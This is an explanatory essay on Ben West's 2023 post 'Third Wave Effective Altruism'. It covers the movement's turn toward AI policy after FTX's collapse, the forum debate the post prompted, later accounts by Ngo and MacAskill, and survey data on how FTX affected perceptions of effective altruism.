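# Ben West's "Third Wave Effective Altruism" and the turn toward AI policy after FTX

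## What Ben West's post says

Ben West published "Third Wave Effective Altruism", a short post, on the Effective Altruism Forum on 17 June 2023. The forum is the main discussion site for effective altruism (EA), a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good with money and careers. West was then running the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which runs the movement's main conferences and the forum. He suggested that EA had passed through two phases, asked whether a third had begun that spring, and sketched three forms it might take. In one, regulating artificial intelligence becomes EA's leading cause.

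### Background: FTX and the public debate about AI

EA took shape around 2010, largely in Oxford and the San Francisco Bay Area. The philosopher William MacAskill, one of its founders, told the political scientist Yascha Mounk in 2025 that it is about "taking seriously the many big problems in the world". EAs compare whole problems, which they call cause areas, as well as charities. They favour neglected cause areas, which have attracted few people and little money so far, because the first million dollars spent on a problem usually does more than the hundredth.

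Global health was the best-known cause in the early years, with malaria nets as the standard example. Many EAs later took up longtermism, the view that affecting the very long-term future is a key moral priority. Longtermists rank anything that might end or permanently damage civilisation above most other problems, so AI safety, the work of preventing severe harm from advanced AI, became one of their top priorities. Some of that work is technical. The rest, called AI policy, is done through laws, regulators, government posts and public advocacy.

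Sam Bankman-Fried took up EA as a student and went into finance to give away what he earned. In 2019 he co-founded FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, and within three years he was a multibillionaire on paper. In February 2022 FTX's charitable foundation opened a grant-making arm, the Future Fund, which planned to give at least $100 million that year, mainly to longtermist projects. MacAskill was an adviser to the fund (80,000 Hours, 2022).

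The money lasted less than a year. In November 2022 customers rushed to withdraw their deposits from FTX, which could not pay them because much of their money had gone to Bankman-Fried's trading firm. The Future Fund's staff resigned on 10 November. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day, and a New York jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. EA had lost a donor whose money many of its organisations were planning around. Its largest remaining funder was Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), an older organisation that spends the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.

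OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, nineteen days after FTX's bankruptcy filing. On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Elon Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio were among the signatories. Within weeks politicians and newspaper editors were discussing a worry that had previously been discussed mostly by specialists. EA's funding shock and AI's arrival in public debate came at nearly the same time, so it is hard to tell which of them changed the movement.

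### West and the Strategy Fortnight

West had been CEA's interim managing director for about ten weeks when he published the essay. In the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Ben West appointed as Interim Managing Director* (4 April 2023), he called it "a cruxy time for EA", meaning that much depended on the choices people made. He also wrote that CEA needed a director who could stay for four years or more, and that he could not promise to. CEA later announced his successor in *Zachary Robinson will be CEA's next CEO*, and Robinson took over in 2024. West has since worked on the technical staff of METR, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, though METR's *Ben West* page now lists him as a former employee.

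The post was part of a two-week event that West organised. In his announcement, *EA Strategy Fortnight (June 12-24)* (2023), West complained that there was little public discussion of EA strategy, especially from leaders of EA organisations. He wrote to those leaders, to people who had shown him private strategy documents, and to others suggested by acquaintances. About half agreed to publish something. West called the result a convenience sample, skewed towards people who find forum posts easy to write, and asked readers not to treat any contribution as an official consensus.

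His list of planned contributions has 28 entries. Five concern AI safety or AI governance, and many of the others deal with EA itself after FTX, including how centralised it should be, how it makes decisions and how to restore trust. MacAskill's contribution, *Decision-making and decentralisation in EA* (2023), belonged to this second group. West's own entry was a study of FTX's effect on EA's brand, and he published a survey summary on this on 16 June. He published the post about waves, which is not on the list, a day later. It takes about three minutes to read. The forum's index page for the event, *EA Strategy Fortnight* (2023), lists it with 233 points and 46 comments.

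### The first two waves

The post centres on a table with one column per wave. West uses "wave" to mean a period in which one scarce resource, one request to supporters, one audience and one leading cause dominate EA. He dates the first wave from 2010 to 2017 and the second from 2017 to 2023, but concedes in footnotes that both starting points are arbitrary. He chose 2017 because the word "longtermism" was coined that year.

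The most important row is "primary constraint". West does not define the phrase, but it usually means the resource whose shortage most limits a movement. Suppose a charity buys malaria nets at $5 apiece and has staff, trucks and villages waiting. Another $5,000 would buy a thousand more nets, while another volunteer would add very little. Now suppose a research group has three years of funding but cannot find anyone able to do the research. One good recruit would help it a lot, and an extra $5,000 would change nothing. In West's model, EA as a whole was short of money during the first wave, like the charity, and short of talent during the second, like the research group.

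The rows for call to action and audience follow fairly directly from the constraint. The first wave was short of money, so West lists donations to effective charities as its call to action and the well-off middle class as its audience. The second wave was short of talent, so it asked people to change careers. Its audience was university students and young professionals, who can change most easily because they have barely begun their careers.

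The flagship causes fit the same pattern, though more loosely. The first wave's was global health and development, which had proven products that more money could buy. The second wave's was longtermism, where much of the work was research that few people were trained to do.

The last row ranks EA's main cities. The first column lists Oxford, the San Francisco Bay Area and Berlin (with a question mark). The second lists the Bay Area, Oxford, London, Washington and Boston. Washington's inclusion is a small sign that some EAs were working close to government well before 2023.

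In the third column West entered a start date of 2023, no end date, and question marks.

West wrote that the boundaries are vague and that the table leaves out animal welfare, the cause that brought him to EA. He still thought it was a decent first approximation.

### Why 2023 might be different

West gave two reasons for thinking that mid-2023 differed in kind from mid-2022. The first was that EA had substantially less money. He attributed this to the collapse of FTX, a general slump in stock and cryptocurrency markets, and a fall in the shares of Facebook's parent company, Meta, which reduced Moskovitz's fortune. He weakened this point in a footnote, where he noted that Meta's shares had recovered since his first draft and asked whether someone could produce an up-to-date account of EA funding.

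The second reason, to which West gave more weight, was that AI safety had become relatively mainstream. He dated the start of the third wave to 22 March 2023, the day of the open letter, rather than to the week in November when FTX failed, though he again called the date arbitrary. Years later, West wrote that he had considered calling the post "EA in a World Where People Actually Listen to Us" and that this title would have been more accurate.

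West then wrote that public concern about AI might not last. He recalled that prominent people had endorsed *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book warning that machines far cleverer than people could escape human control, but that most of them then lost interest. If that happened again, little would have changed. If the concern did last, West thought EA would be in a "qualitatively new regime", in which worries about AI safety would be common and widely reported, and people with expertise in it might be in the room when important decisions were made.

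West also thought the field might become less neglected. That would give EAs a reason to leave AI safety, because an additional EA adds less once governments, universities and companies are working on the problem too, whereas having influence is a reason to stay and use it. West does not state this tension explicitly, but his scenarios differ in whether EAs stay or leave.

### The three scenarios

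West called the scenarios "a few random ideas" and picked them to show how wide the range of possibilities was. He gave none of them dates or a list of cities, but he filled in the other four rows of his first table for each, so readers can compare all five columns.

| | First wave | Second wave | Politics and civil society | Forefront of weirdness | Return to non-AI causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
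| What is scarce | Money | Talent | Political will | Research | Money |
| What EA asks of people | Donate | Change career | Vote and campaign | Do research | Donate |
| Whom it addresses | The well-off middle class | Students, young professionals | US and EU voters | Students who may become researchers | The well-off middle class |
| Leading cause | Global health | Longtermism | AI regulation | Digital sentience | Animal welfare |

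In the politics scenario, a large part of the public wants heavy regulation of AI, and making AI safe turns out to be fairly easy technically. The typical EA project is a grassroots petition for a moratorium on AI. Both premises are needed, because if the technical problems stayed hard, EA would still be short of researchers, much as in the second wave. Political will becomes the main shortage only when someone knows how to make AI safe and the open question is whether governments will require it. This scenario is also the biggest break with EA's past. EA previously addressed donors and graduates, who are small, selected groups, but a movement that addresses the voters of the United States and the European Union has to be understood by nearly everyone.

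In both of the other scenarios, AI safety becomes mainstream and "spins out" of EA into a separate field. The scenarios differ in what the EAs who had worked on AI safety do next.

In the "forefront of weirdness", they stay in EA and move on to questions that mainstream opinion does not yet take seriously. One of West's examples is digital sentience, the question of whether computer programs could have experiences that matter morally. Another is acausal moral trade, the idea that agents who can never communicate might still cooperate by reasoning about what the other would do. EA's role here is to start work on neglected subjects and hand them over once others take them up.

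In one of West's possible futures, effective altruism returns to non-AI causes, the AI safety people leave, and the mood of the first wave comes back. This column is identical to the first wave's, except that the leading cause is animal welfare, which is missing from West's account of the past, instead of global health.

EA turns towards AI policy only in the first of the three scenarios. In the other two, AI policy may flourish, but outside EA.

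The idea of an AI moratorium, part of the politics scenario, soon came up on the forum. *Some reflections on EA Strategy Fortnight* (2023) lists a debate week on whether there should be one among the ideas for follow-up events, and West later organised an AI Pause Debate there. This was a debate among EAs, not a petition for a moratorium.

### MacAskill, the Quakers and abolition

West took the word "waves" from the history of feminism. He credited MacAskill with the idea that EA had been through waves and was entering a third, adding that MacAskill probably framed it a little differently.

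In a footnote to the politics scenario, West borrows another idea from MacAskill, the analogy that the Quakers are to EA as abolition is to AI safety. The Quakers, a small Protestant sect, were among the first groups in Britain and America to organise against slavery, and most founders of the committee that began the British campaign against the slave trade in 1787 were Quakers. Hundreds of thousands of non-Quakers went on to sign petitions, and Parliament banned the trade in 1807. On this analogy, EA is the small, odd, morally serious group that sees a problem early, and AI safety is the cause that wins only when the wider public takes it up.

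The comparison assumes that a small group's early effort can decide whether a great reform happens at all. MacAskill holds a similar view, and told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that abolition was among the huge gains that humanity could have lost. *What We Owe the Past*, an essay in the journal *Logos*, treats his account of British abolition as an example of a "strangely naive understanding of history". In his one-line footnote, West takes no side in that dispute and leaves open whether EA, which has the Quakers' role in the comparison, would remain the core of a mass movement for AI safety or become a minor part of one.

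### What West left open

"Third Wave Effective Altruism" describes three scenarios without ranking them, and West says outright that he does not mean to present them as the likeliest ones. Although the title could suggest a manifesto, the post does not call for EA to become more professional, court mainstream institutions or move into policy. West uses the word "mainstream" only to describe what was happening to AI safety, not to advise EAs. He mentions FTX only as one of several reasons for the shortage of money, and does not argue that its collapse pushed EA towards AI.

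West was also unsure what a third wave should look like or whether one would come, and he wrote that people often overestimate how unusual their own moment is. He asked to hear from anyone who thought that EA was still in its second wave, or that it was drifting into a third and shouldn't be. He also asked for cruxes (questions whose answers would change people's minds) and for forecasts about them. His example was whether digital sentience would become a serious subject without EA's involvement. In the comments, readers disputed his dates and his claim that EA had less money.

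## Objections to the model and later versions of it

Many readers who replied to West found the idea of waves useful but rejected part of how he applied it. Their disagreements over dates are also disagreements about causes. FTX probably set off EA's new phase if it began in November 2022, but the public debate about AI is the likelier trigger if it began in March 2023.

### Where one wave ends and the next begins

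One reader would have split West's second wave in two. In the earlier part, EA was short of talent, the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours became prominent, and Open Philanthropy made money easier to get. Longtermism took over only in the later part, when FTX money arrived and MacAskill published *What We Owe the Future*. The reader thought it was accurate to make this later part very short, because the FTX crisis and the alarm about AI ended it. West's second column pairs longtermism with a call to change careers, but on this account the call came first and for a while was not tied to a particular cause.

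The same reader wanted an extra row for leading thinkers. New people usually lead each wave of a movement, but EA's lists kept repeating a few names, including MacAskill's. AI safety was the only area where new thinkers seemed to be gaining prominence, so it might dominate the next wave "by default", without anyone having decided that EA should turn towards AI.

Someone else pointed out that each cause has its own waves. Work on the long-term future moved from extinction risks to longtermism in general and then back towards AI, while animal advocates began to work on wild animals and invertebrates as well as farmed animals. If so, AI may have displaced other longtermist work without changing the rest of EA much.

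Another reader recalled that the move from the first wave to the second was deliberate, because it followed a strategic review at CEA, whereas events forced the move to the third. Someone replied that CEA's February 2017 update gave mostly administrative reasons for its reorganisation, such as better coordination and the closure of an advisory service for wealthy donors, and did not mention a shift to talent, students or longtermism. The first reader largely accepted this, so the claim that EA planned the earlier move rests on one person's memory.

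### Trust, allies and the Bankman-Fried link

The most direct challenge to West's date came from a reader who agreed that there was a third wave but dated its start to around 10 November 2022, when it became clear that FTX had misled its customers. The reader argued that West had counted only the money, and that EA had also lost trust, prestige, potential allies and the hope of becoming a mass movement. The reader blamed these losses on Bankman-Fried and on two scandals that soon followed, Bostrom's apology for an old racist email and a *Time* article about sexual harassment in EA.

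West answered with his survey summary, which found little effect of FTX on EA's public image. This changed the reader's mind "somewhat", but the reader still expected allies to be harder to find, especially in politics, and thought FTX had destroyed EAs' belief that their movement was on the rise.

According to another comment, technology companies racing to build more capable AI would have every reason to tell voters about Bankman-Fried when EA needed public support for something like AI regulation. In 2023 few people had heard of EA and fewer cared, so a survey could not show what they would think after both sides had campaigned. The political attacks on EA in 2026 test this prediction.

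An earlier test came in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and newspapers blamed the board members' ties to EA. West repeated in *Ben_West's Quick takes* (2021), his running thread of short notes, that FTX had hardly changed the average person's view of EA. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, called the evidence "shoddy" and replied that reputation is "lazily-evaluated", a programming term for values computed only when needed. He meant that people form a view of EA only when it starts to affect them, and that they then find FTX. When he searched for "Effective Altruism OpenAI", the top five results all mentioned FTX or Bankman-Fried.

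West objected that people could mention FTX without having changed their opinion of effective altruism. He had searched Twitter for "effective altruism", and the first reference to FTX came in the 36th tweet. Habryka sorted the results by date and found three references in the first ten. Some days later West also sorted by date, read forty tweets and found none. He concluded that such searches return whatever people are discussing that day. Neither man's evidence settles the original point, which was about political allies and opponents, a much smaller group than the public. West had allowed that some groups, such as OpenAI's staff, might have changed their minds.

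### Whether EA had less money

A reader supplied the up-to-date funding figures that West had asked for:

- The S&P 500 index of American shares, with dividends included, was within 6% of its record, and had spent only about four months above its current level.
- Meta's shares were 26% below their peak but at their highest since January 2022.
- Moskovitz's fortune was about $7 billion below its peak.
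- Three organisations that direct donations had grown, by the reader's estimate: GiveWell to two or three times its earlier level, Founders Pledge to three times and Giving What We Can to one and a half.

The reader expected total funding outside FTX to be about the same as before, and bet that EA had more money committed than during the first 70% of the second wave, up to roughly early 2021. This is a problem for West's table because he had described those years as short of talent. If EA had more money in June 2023 than it had then, money can hardly have become its main shortage again. On these estimates, West's contrast holds between 2023 and the FTX boom, but not between 2023 and the second wave as a whole.

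A donor's wealth is different from the amount available for grants, though, and organisations that had hired on the promise of FTX money were short of funds regardless of the stock market. The reader also thought that the wave model captured "the prevailing narrative", which may be the fairest description of the money row, since it records how much money EAs felt they had.

### Events in the world and moods in EA

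A reader who had commented on West's draft raised a subtler objection to his second reason, that AI safety had become mainstream. The reader suspected that EAs overreact to changes in what people around them are saying, which often fade in a few weeks, but react too slowly to real events, such as the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Public concern about AI could be either a passing change or a real one. The reader saw decent signs that it was real, including the interest of governments, but wanted someone to study how often such surges of concern had lasted in the past.

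The reader also sketched other third waves. In one, AI safety grows so much that EAs' share of the field falls to a hundredth of what it was, and they fail to notice that they are no longer its biggest players. In another, AI safety becomes so politically divisive that EAs are the only safety advocates still willing to work with AI companies.

One commenter noted that West's post mixed evidence about the world with evidence about EA. Within EA, the commenter argued, a third wave had clearly begun, because funders were paying for groups devoted to AI and people were "doing policy and advocacy in a way I've never seen before". This is one person's impression, but it is the thread's clearest report that a turn towards policy was under way, and it does not depend on whether the public stayed worried about AI.

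### One movement, one leading cause

West's table assumes that EA stays a single movement. One reader thought a break-up likely enough to deserve at least a footnote. The break-up could be friendly, since people who want to study digital sentience and people who want to fund animal charities might do better apart, or bitter, if the fallout from FTX or further reports of sexual assault destroyed confidence in EA's central institutions. EA might also come to resemble feminism, whose factions criticise one another harshly while all calling themselves feminists. In any of these cases, "the third wave of EA" might be several waves, with AI policy the leading cause in only one.

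Others doubted that the first wave had ended. A reader living far from EA's main cities wrote that poverty and disease still drew most people to the movement, and that EA's website still mostly described first-wave work. The reader added that this work included more than donating, since EAs could also press governments to spend their aid budgets better, for example by giving poor people cash instead of running costlier projects. West's table has no place for policy work unrelated to AI, because politics appears there only alongside AI regulation.

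### Political capital

The comment that comes closest to advocating West's politics scenario recommended Australia's Good Ancestors Project as a model. The project had approached policymakers, organised an open letter to the government, made a formal submission to a government inquiry and guided individual EAs through writing their own. The commenter credited Greg, from the project, with the argument that EAs had worked hard at using their financial and career capital but had neglected their political capital, meaning their influence as citizens.

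This fits West's table, with political influence as the third resource after money and careers. But the commenter's version of politics takes much less effort than a mass petition, because anyone can send a submission to an inquiry and have it read. It also works better with several causes. A government may hold an inquiry on AI one year and on animal welfare the next, so a group that cares about both can take part more often, and its members can help with each other's submissions. The commenter called AI policy apparently the highest priority at the time. They did not go as far as saying that EA should take this route, but recommended exploring it in countries with well-developed EA communities.

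Another reader warned against rebuilding EA around whatever the third wave turned out to need, because if waves last about seven years, a fourth will come. The reader compared the problem to a version of Settlers of Catan, a board game in which players collect resources such as brick and wheat. In this version, the scoring rules change every seven turns, players learn the new rules only some turns later, and new sources of supply take a long time to build. A player with no brick may then be stuck, and extra brick helps little if a player already has plenty, so the sensible strategy is to keep a basic supply of every resource.

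Applied to 2023, the argument favours some investment in policy, because EA had little policy capacity and could not build it quickly. It also counts against moving everyone into policy, since something else might be more useful in a fourth wave.

### The third wave that FTX was going to pay for

Jakob (2022) announced a third wave before West did, in *The 3rd wave of EA is coming*, posted to the forum on 19 August 2022, less than three months before FTX failed. Jakob wrote that the movement was reaching adulthood. In this account, the first wave ended in 2011, when EA's founders chose the movement's name, and the second lasted about a decade. Jakob expected the third to bring much more public attention and a sustained rise in spending, perhaps to between two and five times the earlier level. The signs included the opening of the Future Fund and the attention paid to donations for Carrick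 Flynn, a candidate for Congress who had previously worked on AI governance at Oxford. Flynn's campaign shows that some EAs were already trying electoral politics while FTX was rich.

Like West, Jakob asked which resource was scarce. Jakob thought it was talent, or the ability to turn money into good projects, because grantmakers had more money than projects to spend it on. EAs should, in Jakob's view, worry less about cost and become more ambitious. The post also called this a precarious moment for the movement's values, and named Bankman-Fried among the leaders who would need to take extra care.

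Commenters immediately questioned the funding. Evan Gaensbauer estimated that the sum committed to EA causes had almost tripled between 2020 and 2021, and that the fall in cryptocurrencies had since wiped out about half of the gain. Chris Leong added that the fortunes behind EA were too closely correlated. That November, Jakob added a notice at the top of the post saying that parts of it might no longer be relevant.

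Jakob and West, writing ten months apart, both saw EA moving into public view but gave opposite accounts of its money. Jakob projected an unusually rich year into the future, a good example of the overreaction that West's reader described. His forecast also weakens the simple explanation that FTX's collapse pushed EA into politics, because the public attention and political donations came before the collapse.

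### "People Actually Listen to Us"

West recalled his unused title, "EA in a World Where People Actually Listen to Us", on 19 November 2024, prompted by *Situational Awareness*, a long essay that Leopold Aschenbrenner had published that June. Aschenbrenner, who had worked for the Future Fund and then OpenAI, argued that AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people at most intellectual work) could arrive within a few years and that the United States had to reach it before China. West had once thought it self-important to worry that talking about AI's power might start an arms race, because he assumed defence leaders would never listen to "some random internet charity nerds". He wrote that they were now listening and changing policy.

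His readers connected this with a report published the same day, in which a commission advising Congress on China called for a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to build AGI. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit thought Aschenbrenner's essay had plausibly done enough harm to make EA's total effect on the world negative. He thought EAs were very good at finding places where a small push has large effects, but had no comparable method for deciding what to do there.

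David Mathers asked how anyone knew that the essay had influenced the commission. He searched the report and found that it did not name Aschenbrenner. Michael Dickens checked the list of testimonies and found one organisation with links to EA, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank in Washington. A quick read of its two submissions showed no clear call for a race. Nobody in the thread produced direct evidence of influence, so the case for it rests on timing and the similarity of the ideas.

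They also disagreed about what EAs in policy believed. Dickens said that the overwhelming majority of EAs working on AI safety opposed an arms race, so the commission had either not listened to them or listened selectively. Habryka had heard rumours, which he thought about as likely to be true as false, that many EA policy people in Washington had been hawkish on China for years. He thought this was because it is very damaging there to say both that AI will be extremely powerful and that there is no hurry to beat China to it. A commenter called Dicentra remembered the opposite about CSET, which had argued in its early research that China was less advanced in AI than Washington believed. Both accepted that some of the same people had supported limits on chip exports to China. Habryka saw those limits as a central example of hawkishness, while Dicentra called them ambiguous, because they held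 China back without necessarily speeding up American AI.

Dickens then argued that racing was a bad idea even if there was only a 5% chance that making AI safe would be hard. Habryka replied that many people in policy regard an AI loyal to the Chinese government as about as bad as an AI that escapes human control. For them, a race makes sense if it lowers the chance of the first outcome by more than it raises the chance of the second. This reasoning depends on the two outcomes being about equally bad, which both men rejected. Dickens pointed out that China's leaders presumably also want humans to exist and mostly have good lives.

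West eventually described the third wave less flatteringly, as people picking out the catchiest of EA's ideas and filtering them through what they already believe. By November 2024 it seemed that EA's ideas could reach influential people without EA's experts, and without the parts most EAs cared about. West said he wished there were more debate about whether EA should stay at the "forefront of weirdness" now that someone with access to nuclear codes might read what EAs wrote.

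### Ngo's case for political judgement

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, gave his own account of three waves at an EA conference in Boston in 2024. *Third-wave AI safety needs sociopolitical thinking* (Ngo, 2025), the transcript published on 27 March 2025, treats EA and AI safety as one history. In his first wave, from about 2005 to 2013, people worked out what mattered. In the second, they founded organisations. In the third, what they did began to affect the whole world, and his examples include FTX's collapse, ChatGPT, the open letters and the government summits on AI safety.

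Ngo therefore agrees with West about the timing and about influence, but in his account the required skill changes from wave to wave, rather than the scarce resource. In the second wave it made sense to try many bold projects and hope for a few huge successes, since a bad start-up usually does nothing worse than close. A bad AI law, however, can do as much harm as a sound one would do good. Ngo concluded that EAs could no longer aim just for large effects and had to make sure the effects were good.

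He used environmentalism as a warning, arguing that it had blocked nuclear power and that its own regulations had obstructed clean energy. He could imagine AI safety failing similarly, through rules that concentrate power over AI in a few hands or stop companies from adopting safety techniques. He asked his audience to take these claims about 80% as strongly as he stated them.

Ngo's first remedy was "virtue ethics", which meant putting people of good character, who do the right thing for the right reasons, in charge of sensitive work. He argued that rules against lying or fraud are not enough in politics because it has too few clear lines. His second remedy was sociopolitical thinking, the study of the underlying forces that shape whole societies. He wanted AI regulation to have checks and balances like those of the American constitution, so that both political sides could trust it.

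On LessWrong, Raymond Arnold, who posts as Raemon, replied that nobody can act on "be virtuous" until someone says which virtues matter. Noosphere89 objected that oil, gas and coal companies had caused climate change, regardless of what environmentalists did about nuclear power, and that weighing consequences more carefully would have prevented the movement's mistakes. Noosphere89 also thought advocates had tried to use public concern about AI too early, and agreed that the 2023 pause letter should have waited until spring 2026, when ordinary people might be frightened.

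A third critic, Isopropylpod, accused Ngo of political naivety for describing Elon Musk's AI company as an attempt to decentralise power. Ngo conceded that he should have distinguished political groups' stated aims from what he thought they wanted. His mistake awkwardly supports his thesis, since it shows how hard the kind of thinking he asks for can be.

### MacAskill's third way

MacAskill proposed a different direction for EA in an October 2025 essay based on a memo for a meeting of EA leaders. He saw AI safety becoming a field with its own institutions, and AI safety groups displacing EA groups at universities. Some people he met regarded EA as a "legacy movement" that could now fade away. Others wanted it to return to global health and animal welfare.

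MacAskill proposed that EA should instead help society through the arrival of AGI and work on questions that AI safety usually leaves out. These include what character AI systems should have, whether they deserve welfare protections or rights, how to stop a small group from using AI to seize power, and who should govern space. He suggested that perhaps 15% of EAs should work mainly on these questions at first, rising to 30% or more, and that about half of EA's online debate should be about the transition to a world with AGI. Under his proposal, EA would also continue its work on global health, animal welfare and AI safety.

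MacAskill compared the plan to West's "forefront of weirdness" in a footnote. He argued that AI safety was no longer so neglected, because it had training programmes and some technical research jobs paid around $1 million a year including shares. He judged that an extra person would usually do more good in the new areas than in technical safety or in governance work aimed at safety. This is nearly the opposite of calling for EA to turn to AI policy, although some of his new areas, such as protecting democracy, are thoroughly political.

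He also disagreed with West about what is scarce. With some diffidence, MacAskill borrowed a formula from economics:

V = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

Here V is the good EA does, K is its money, L is its labour, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much money matters relative to labour. A, which has no equivalent in West's model, stands for EA's culture, institutions and knowledge. If money and labour both double, the same improvement in A does twice as much good. MacAskill expected billions of dollars in new donations from people whose AI shares had soared, so he thought EA should now put more effort into improving A than into recruiting or raising funds.

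One commenter replied that some of the new problems might be impossible to solve without pausing AI development for decades, and that people who built careers on solving them could become overconfident and make a pause harder to achieve. MacAskill answered that he also favoured slowing down, but that each doubling of the available time was about equally valuable. Stretching a burst of AI progress from six months to a year would then be as valuable as stretching it from ten years to twenty, and far easier.

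MacAskill most sharply criticised how EA had behaved since FTX. He thought people at its core had fallen into a "PR mentality", asking what would be good for EA's brand before asking what was true. He did not claim to know what EA should have done just after the collapse, but he believed the habit had persisted, caused EA's online discussion to decline and done little for its reputation. He based this on his own impressions, not measurements.

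The readers who worried in 2023 about lost allies had expected EA's association with Bankman-Fried to harm it. MacAskill agreed that EA could no longer hope to be liked by nearly everyone, and listed hostility from the left over billionaires, from the right over a Californian AI safety bill and from the technology industry over Altman's dismissal. He found this liberating, because further controversy would do EA less damage. That reasoning suits a movement whose job is to have ideas early, but it is harder to reconcile with West's politics scenario, in which EA has to win over voters.

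## What surveys and activity figures show

West's *How has FTX’s collapse affected public perception of EA?* (June 2023) summarized surveys of EAs, students and the American public. He concluded that, overall, the collapse had not changed people's feelings about EA very much. Several readers thought the same figures showed serious damage, but they were looking mainly at EAs, while West's conclusion also covered people who had barely heard of EA.

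### Attitudes in the first months

The figures on EAs came from Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that runs the EA Survey, a regular poll of people in the movement. The 2022 survey was already open when FTX failed. In December, Rethink Priorities and CEA added questions about the crisis, which about 1,300 people answered. Satisfaction with the EA community had fallen by 0.5 to 1 point, to about 7.5 out of 10, and over 30% of respondents had substantially lost trust in EA's leaders or public figures. About half had new concerns about EA's central organisations, leaders or norms, but only a quarter had concerns about EA's principles.

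One reader had only seen satisfaction scales like this give results between about 7 and 9.5, because someone who would give EA a 3 has probably left and doesn't answer its surveys. If the usable range is 2.5 points, a fall of 0.5 to 1 point is 20% to 40% of it.

The fall was also uneven. Another commenter took the 951 people who had given ratings for both before and after FTX, and found that 43% had gone down, 53% had stayed the same and 4% had gone up. Those who went down lost about one and a half points on average. The commenter also worked out a "probability of superiority", which is roughly the share of people who would say they had been happier before FTX if they had to choose. It adds the share whose rating fell to half the share whose rating did not change:

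42.7% + ½ × 53.2% = 69.3%

A result of 50% would mean no shift in either direction. The commenter estimated that 69.3% corresponds to a shift of about 0.7 standard deviations, and advised readers to think about what losing a point would mean to them instead of looking up whether 0.7 counts as "medium".

Few people outside EA seemed to connect it with FTX. Between November 2022 and February 2023, Rethink Priorities surveyed university students, most of whom had never come across EA. Of the 233 who had, 13 (5.6%) mentioned FTX or Bankman-Fried when explaining what EA meant or where they had first heard of it. West originally reported 18, but corrected the figure when he realised that five of them had not encountered EA. A reader pointed out that neither question would identify most of the people whose opinion of EA had dropped. A student who thinks less of EA because of FTX can still define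 EA without mentioning FTX.

Among American adults who knew of EA in early 2023, about 99% did not mention FTX. The few who knew of both thought much less of EA, by about 1.5 standard deviations, though this estimate is very uncertain.

Later polls had similar results. For *Pulse 2024*, Rethink Priorities surveyed 4,890 American adults between July and September 2024. About 12% said they had heard of EA, but only about 2% could describe it even loosely. Nine people mentioned FTX in their explanations, and all nine had a negative view of EA. They were more than half of the respondents with negative views, which suggests that FTX mattered a lot to EA's critics, though the survey found few of them.

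Rethink Priorities repeated the survey with about 5,600 adults between February and April 2025. By then 16% had heard of FTX, down three points from the year before, and 65–70% of those who knew EA viewed it positively. People who had heard of FTX still rated EA lower than those who had not. Among respondents new to EA, 67% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans liked the idea after reading a short description that listed AI among the risks EAs work on. Approval had slipped most among Republicans, older people and those with less education.

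None of these polls isolates the views of the people who matter most to AI policy. West had heard that people working in policy were unusually alarmed by FTX. He found this plausible, but guessed that EAs in policy overestimate how much outsiders care about EA's dramas. A reader asked about groups such as machine-learning researchers and the Bay Area technology scene, and West replied that he knew of no plans to survey them.

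### What people did in 2023

In October 2023 the author of *How has FTX’s collapse impacted EA?* compiled public figures on what people did, most of which had turned for the worse around the time of the collapse:

- EA's newsletter had gained about 290 subscribers a month from June 2020 to November 2022. It then lost about 150 a month until September 2023.
- New pledges at Giving What We Can, whose members promise to give away 10% of their income, fell by about 70%.
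- The number of people donating each month through EA Funds, which passes donations on to EA projects, had risen year on year in every month since 2017. In December 2022 it began to fall, and by September 2023 it was about 20% lower than a year earlier.
- The forum's monthly logged-in users had more than doubled in the year to October 2022. By August 2023 there were no more of them than a year before.

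80,000 Hours was the main exception. Its website traffic, newsletter sign-ups, podcast listening and applications for career advice dipped in the first half of 2023 but recovered in the third quarter. A staff member said the website figures depended heavily on marketing, which 80,000 Hours had cut back in late 2022. She also thought that late 2022 had been unusually good, and that much of the apparent decline elsewhere was therefore a return to normal growth. The compilation's author accepted this explanation for 80,000 Hours but not for the newsletter, which had grown steadily for years and then shrunk.

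Some of the other figures are less reliable than they look. A CEA analyst found an error in the newsletter data and said that subscriptions had been flat since mid-2023 rather than continuing to fall. The author had only a total for new pledges from April to September 2023 (131) and spread it evenly over the six months, so the data could not show a recovery within that period.

EAs could still rate their community 7.5 out of 10 while its growth stopped, because growth depends on a small number of people at its edges. The newsletter went from gaining 290 subscribers a month to losing 150, a swing of less than 1% of its nearly 59,000 subscribers. New pledges come from people who are not yet members and who usually need someone to ask them, and a member can be fairly satisfied with EA but still not want to bring it up with a friend. Luke Freeman, who led Giving What We Can, had found that the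 organization's most enthusiastic supporters, who were also the most likely to have followed the scandal, had become less willing to recommend it.

Freeman thought that FTX had done more damage than most EAs recognised, but that the compilation overstated the damage. During the crisis, the board of Effective Ventures, the charity that housed both Giving What We Can and CEA, had told his team to pause its year-end giving campaigns for legal reasons. Large donations had also been shrinking since early 2022, when shares and cryptocurrencies fell.

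The author replied that bitcoin had lost about two thirds of its value before FTX failed, and that American inflation had been high since 2021, so neither explained why the decline began in November 2022 or why people used the forum less. This is a good argument that FTX was the main cause, but it doesn't show how FTX's collapse led to the decline. Fewer pledges could mean that people no longer trusted EA, that organisations had less money for outreach, or that lawyers had told them to keep quiet. CEA and others had also reduced their outreach after the collapse. The author deliberately put off explaining the decline and asked organisations for data that might help, such as whether the newsletter was losing old readers or failing to attract new ones.

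### The follow-up survey

In October 2023 West predicted that members' opinions would move back towards their level before FTX. This had not happened when Rethink Priorities surveyed 398 people between 11 December 2023 and 3 January 2024. Their average satisfaction was 6.77, slightly below the 6.99 among people who had taken the 2022 survey after the collapse. West's figure of 7.5 probably covers a different set of respondents, so it is not a fair baseline for measuring the fall.

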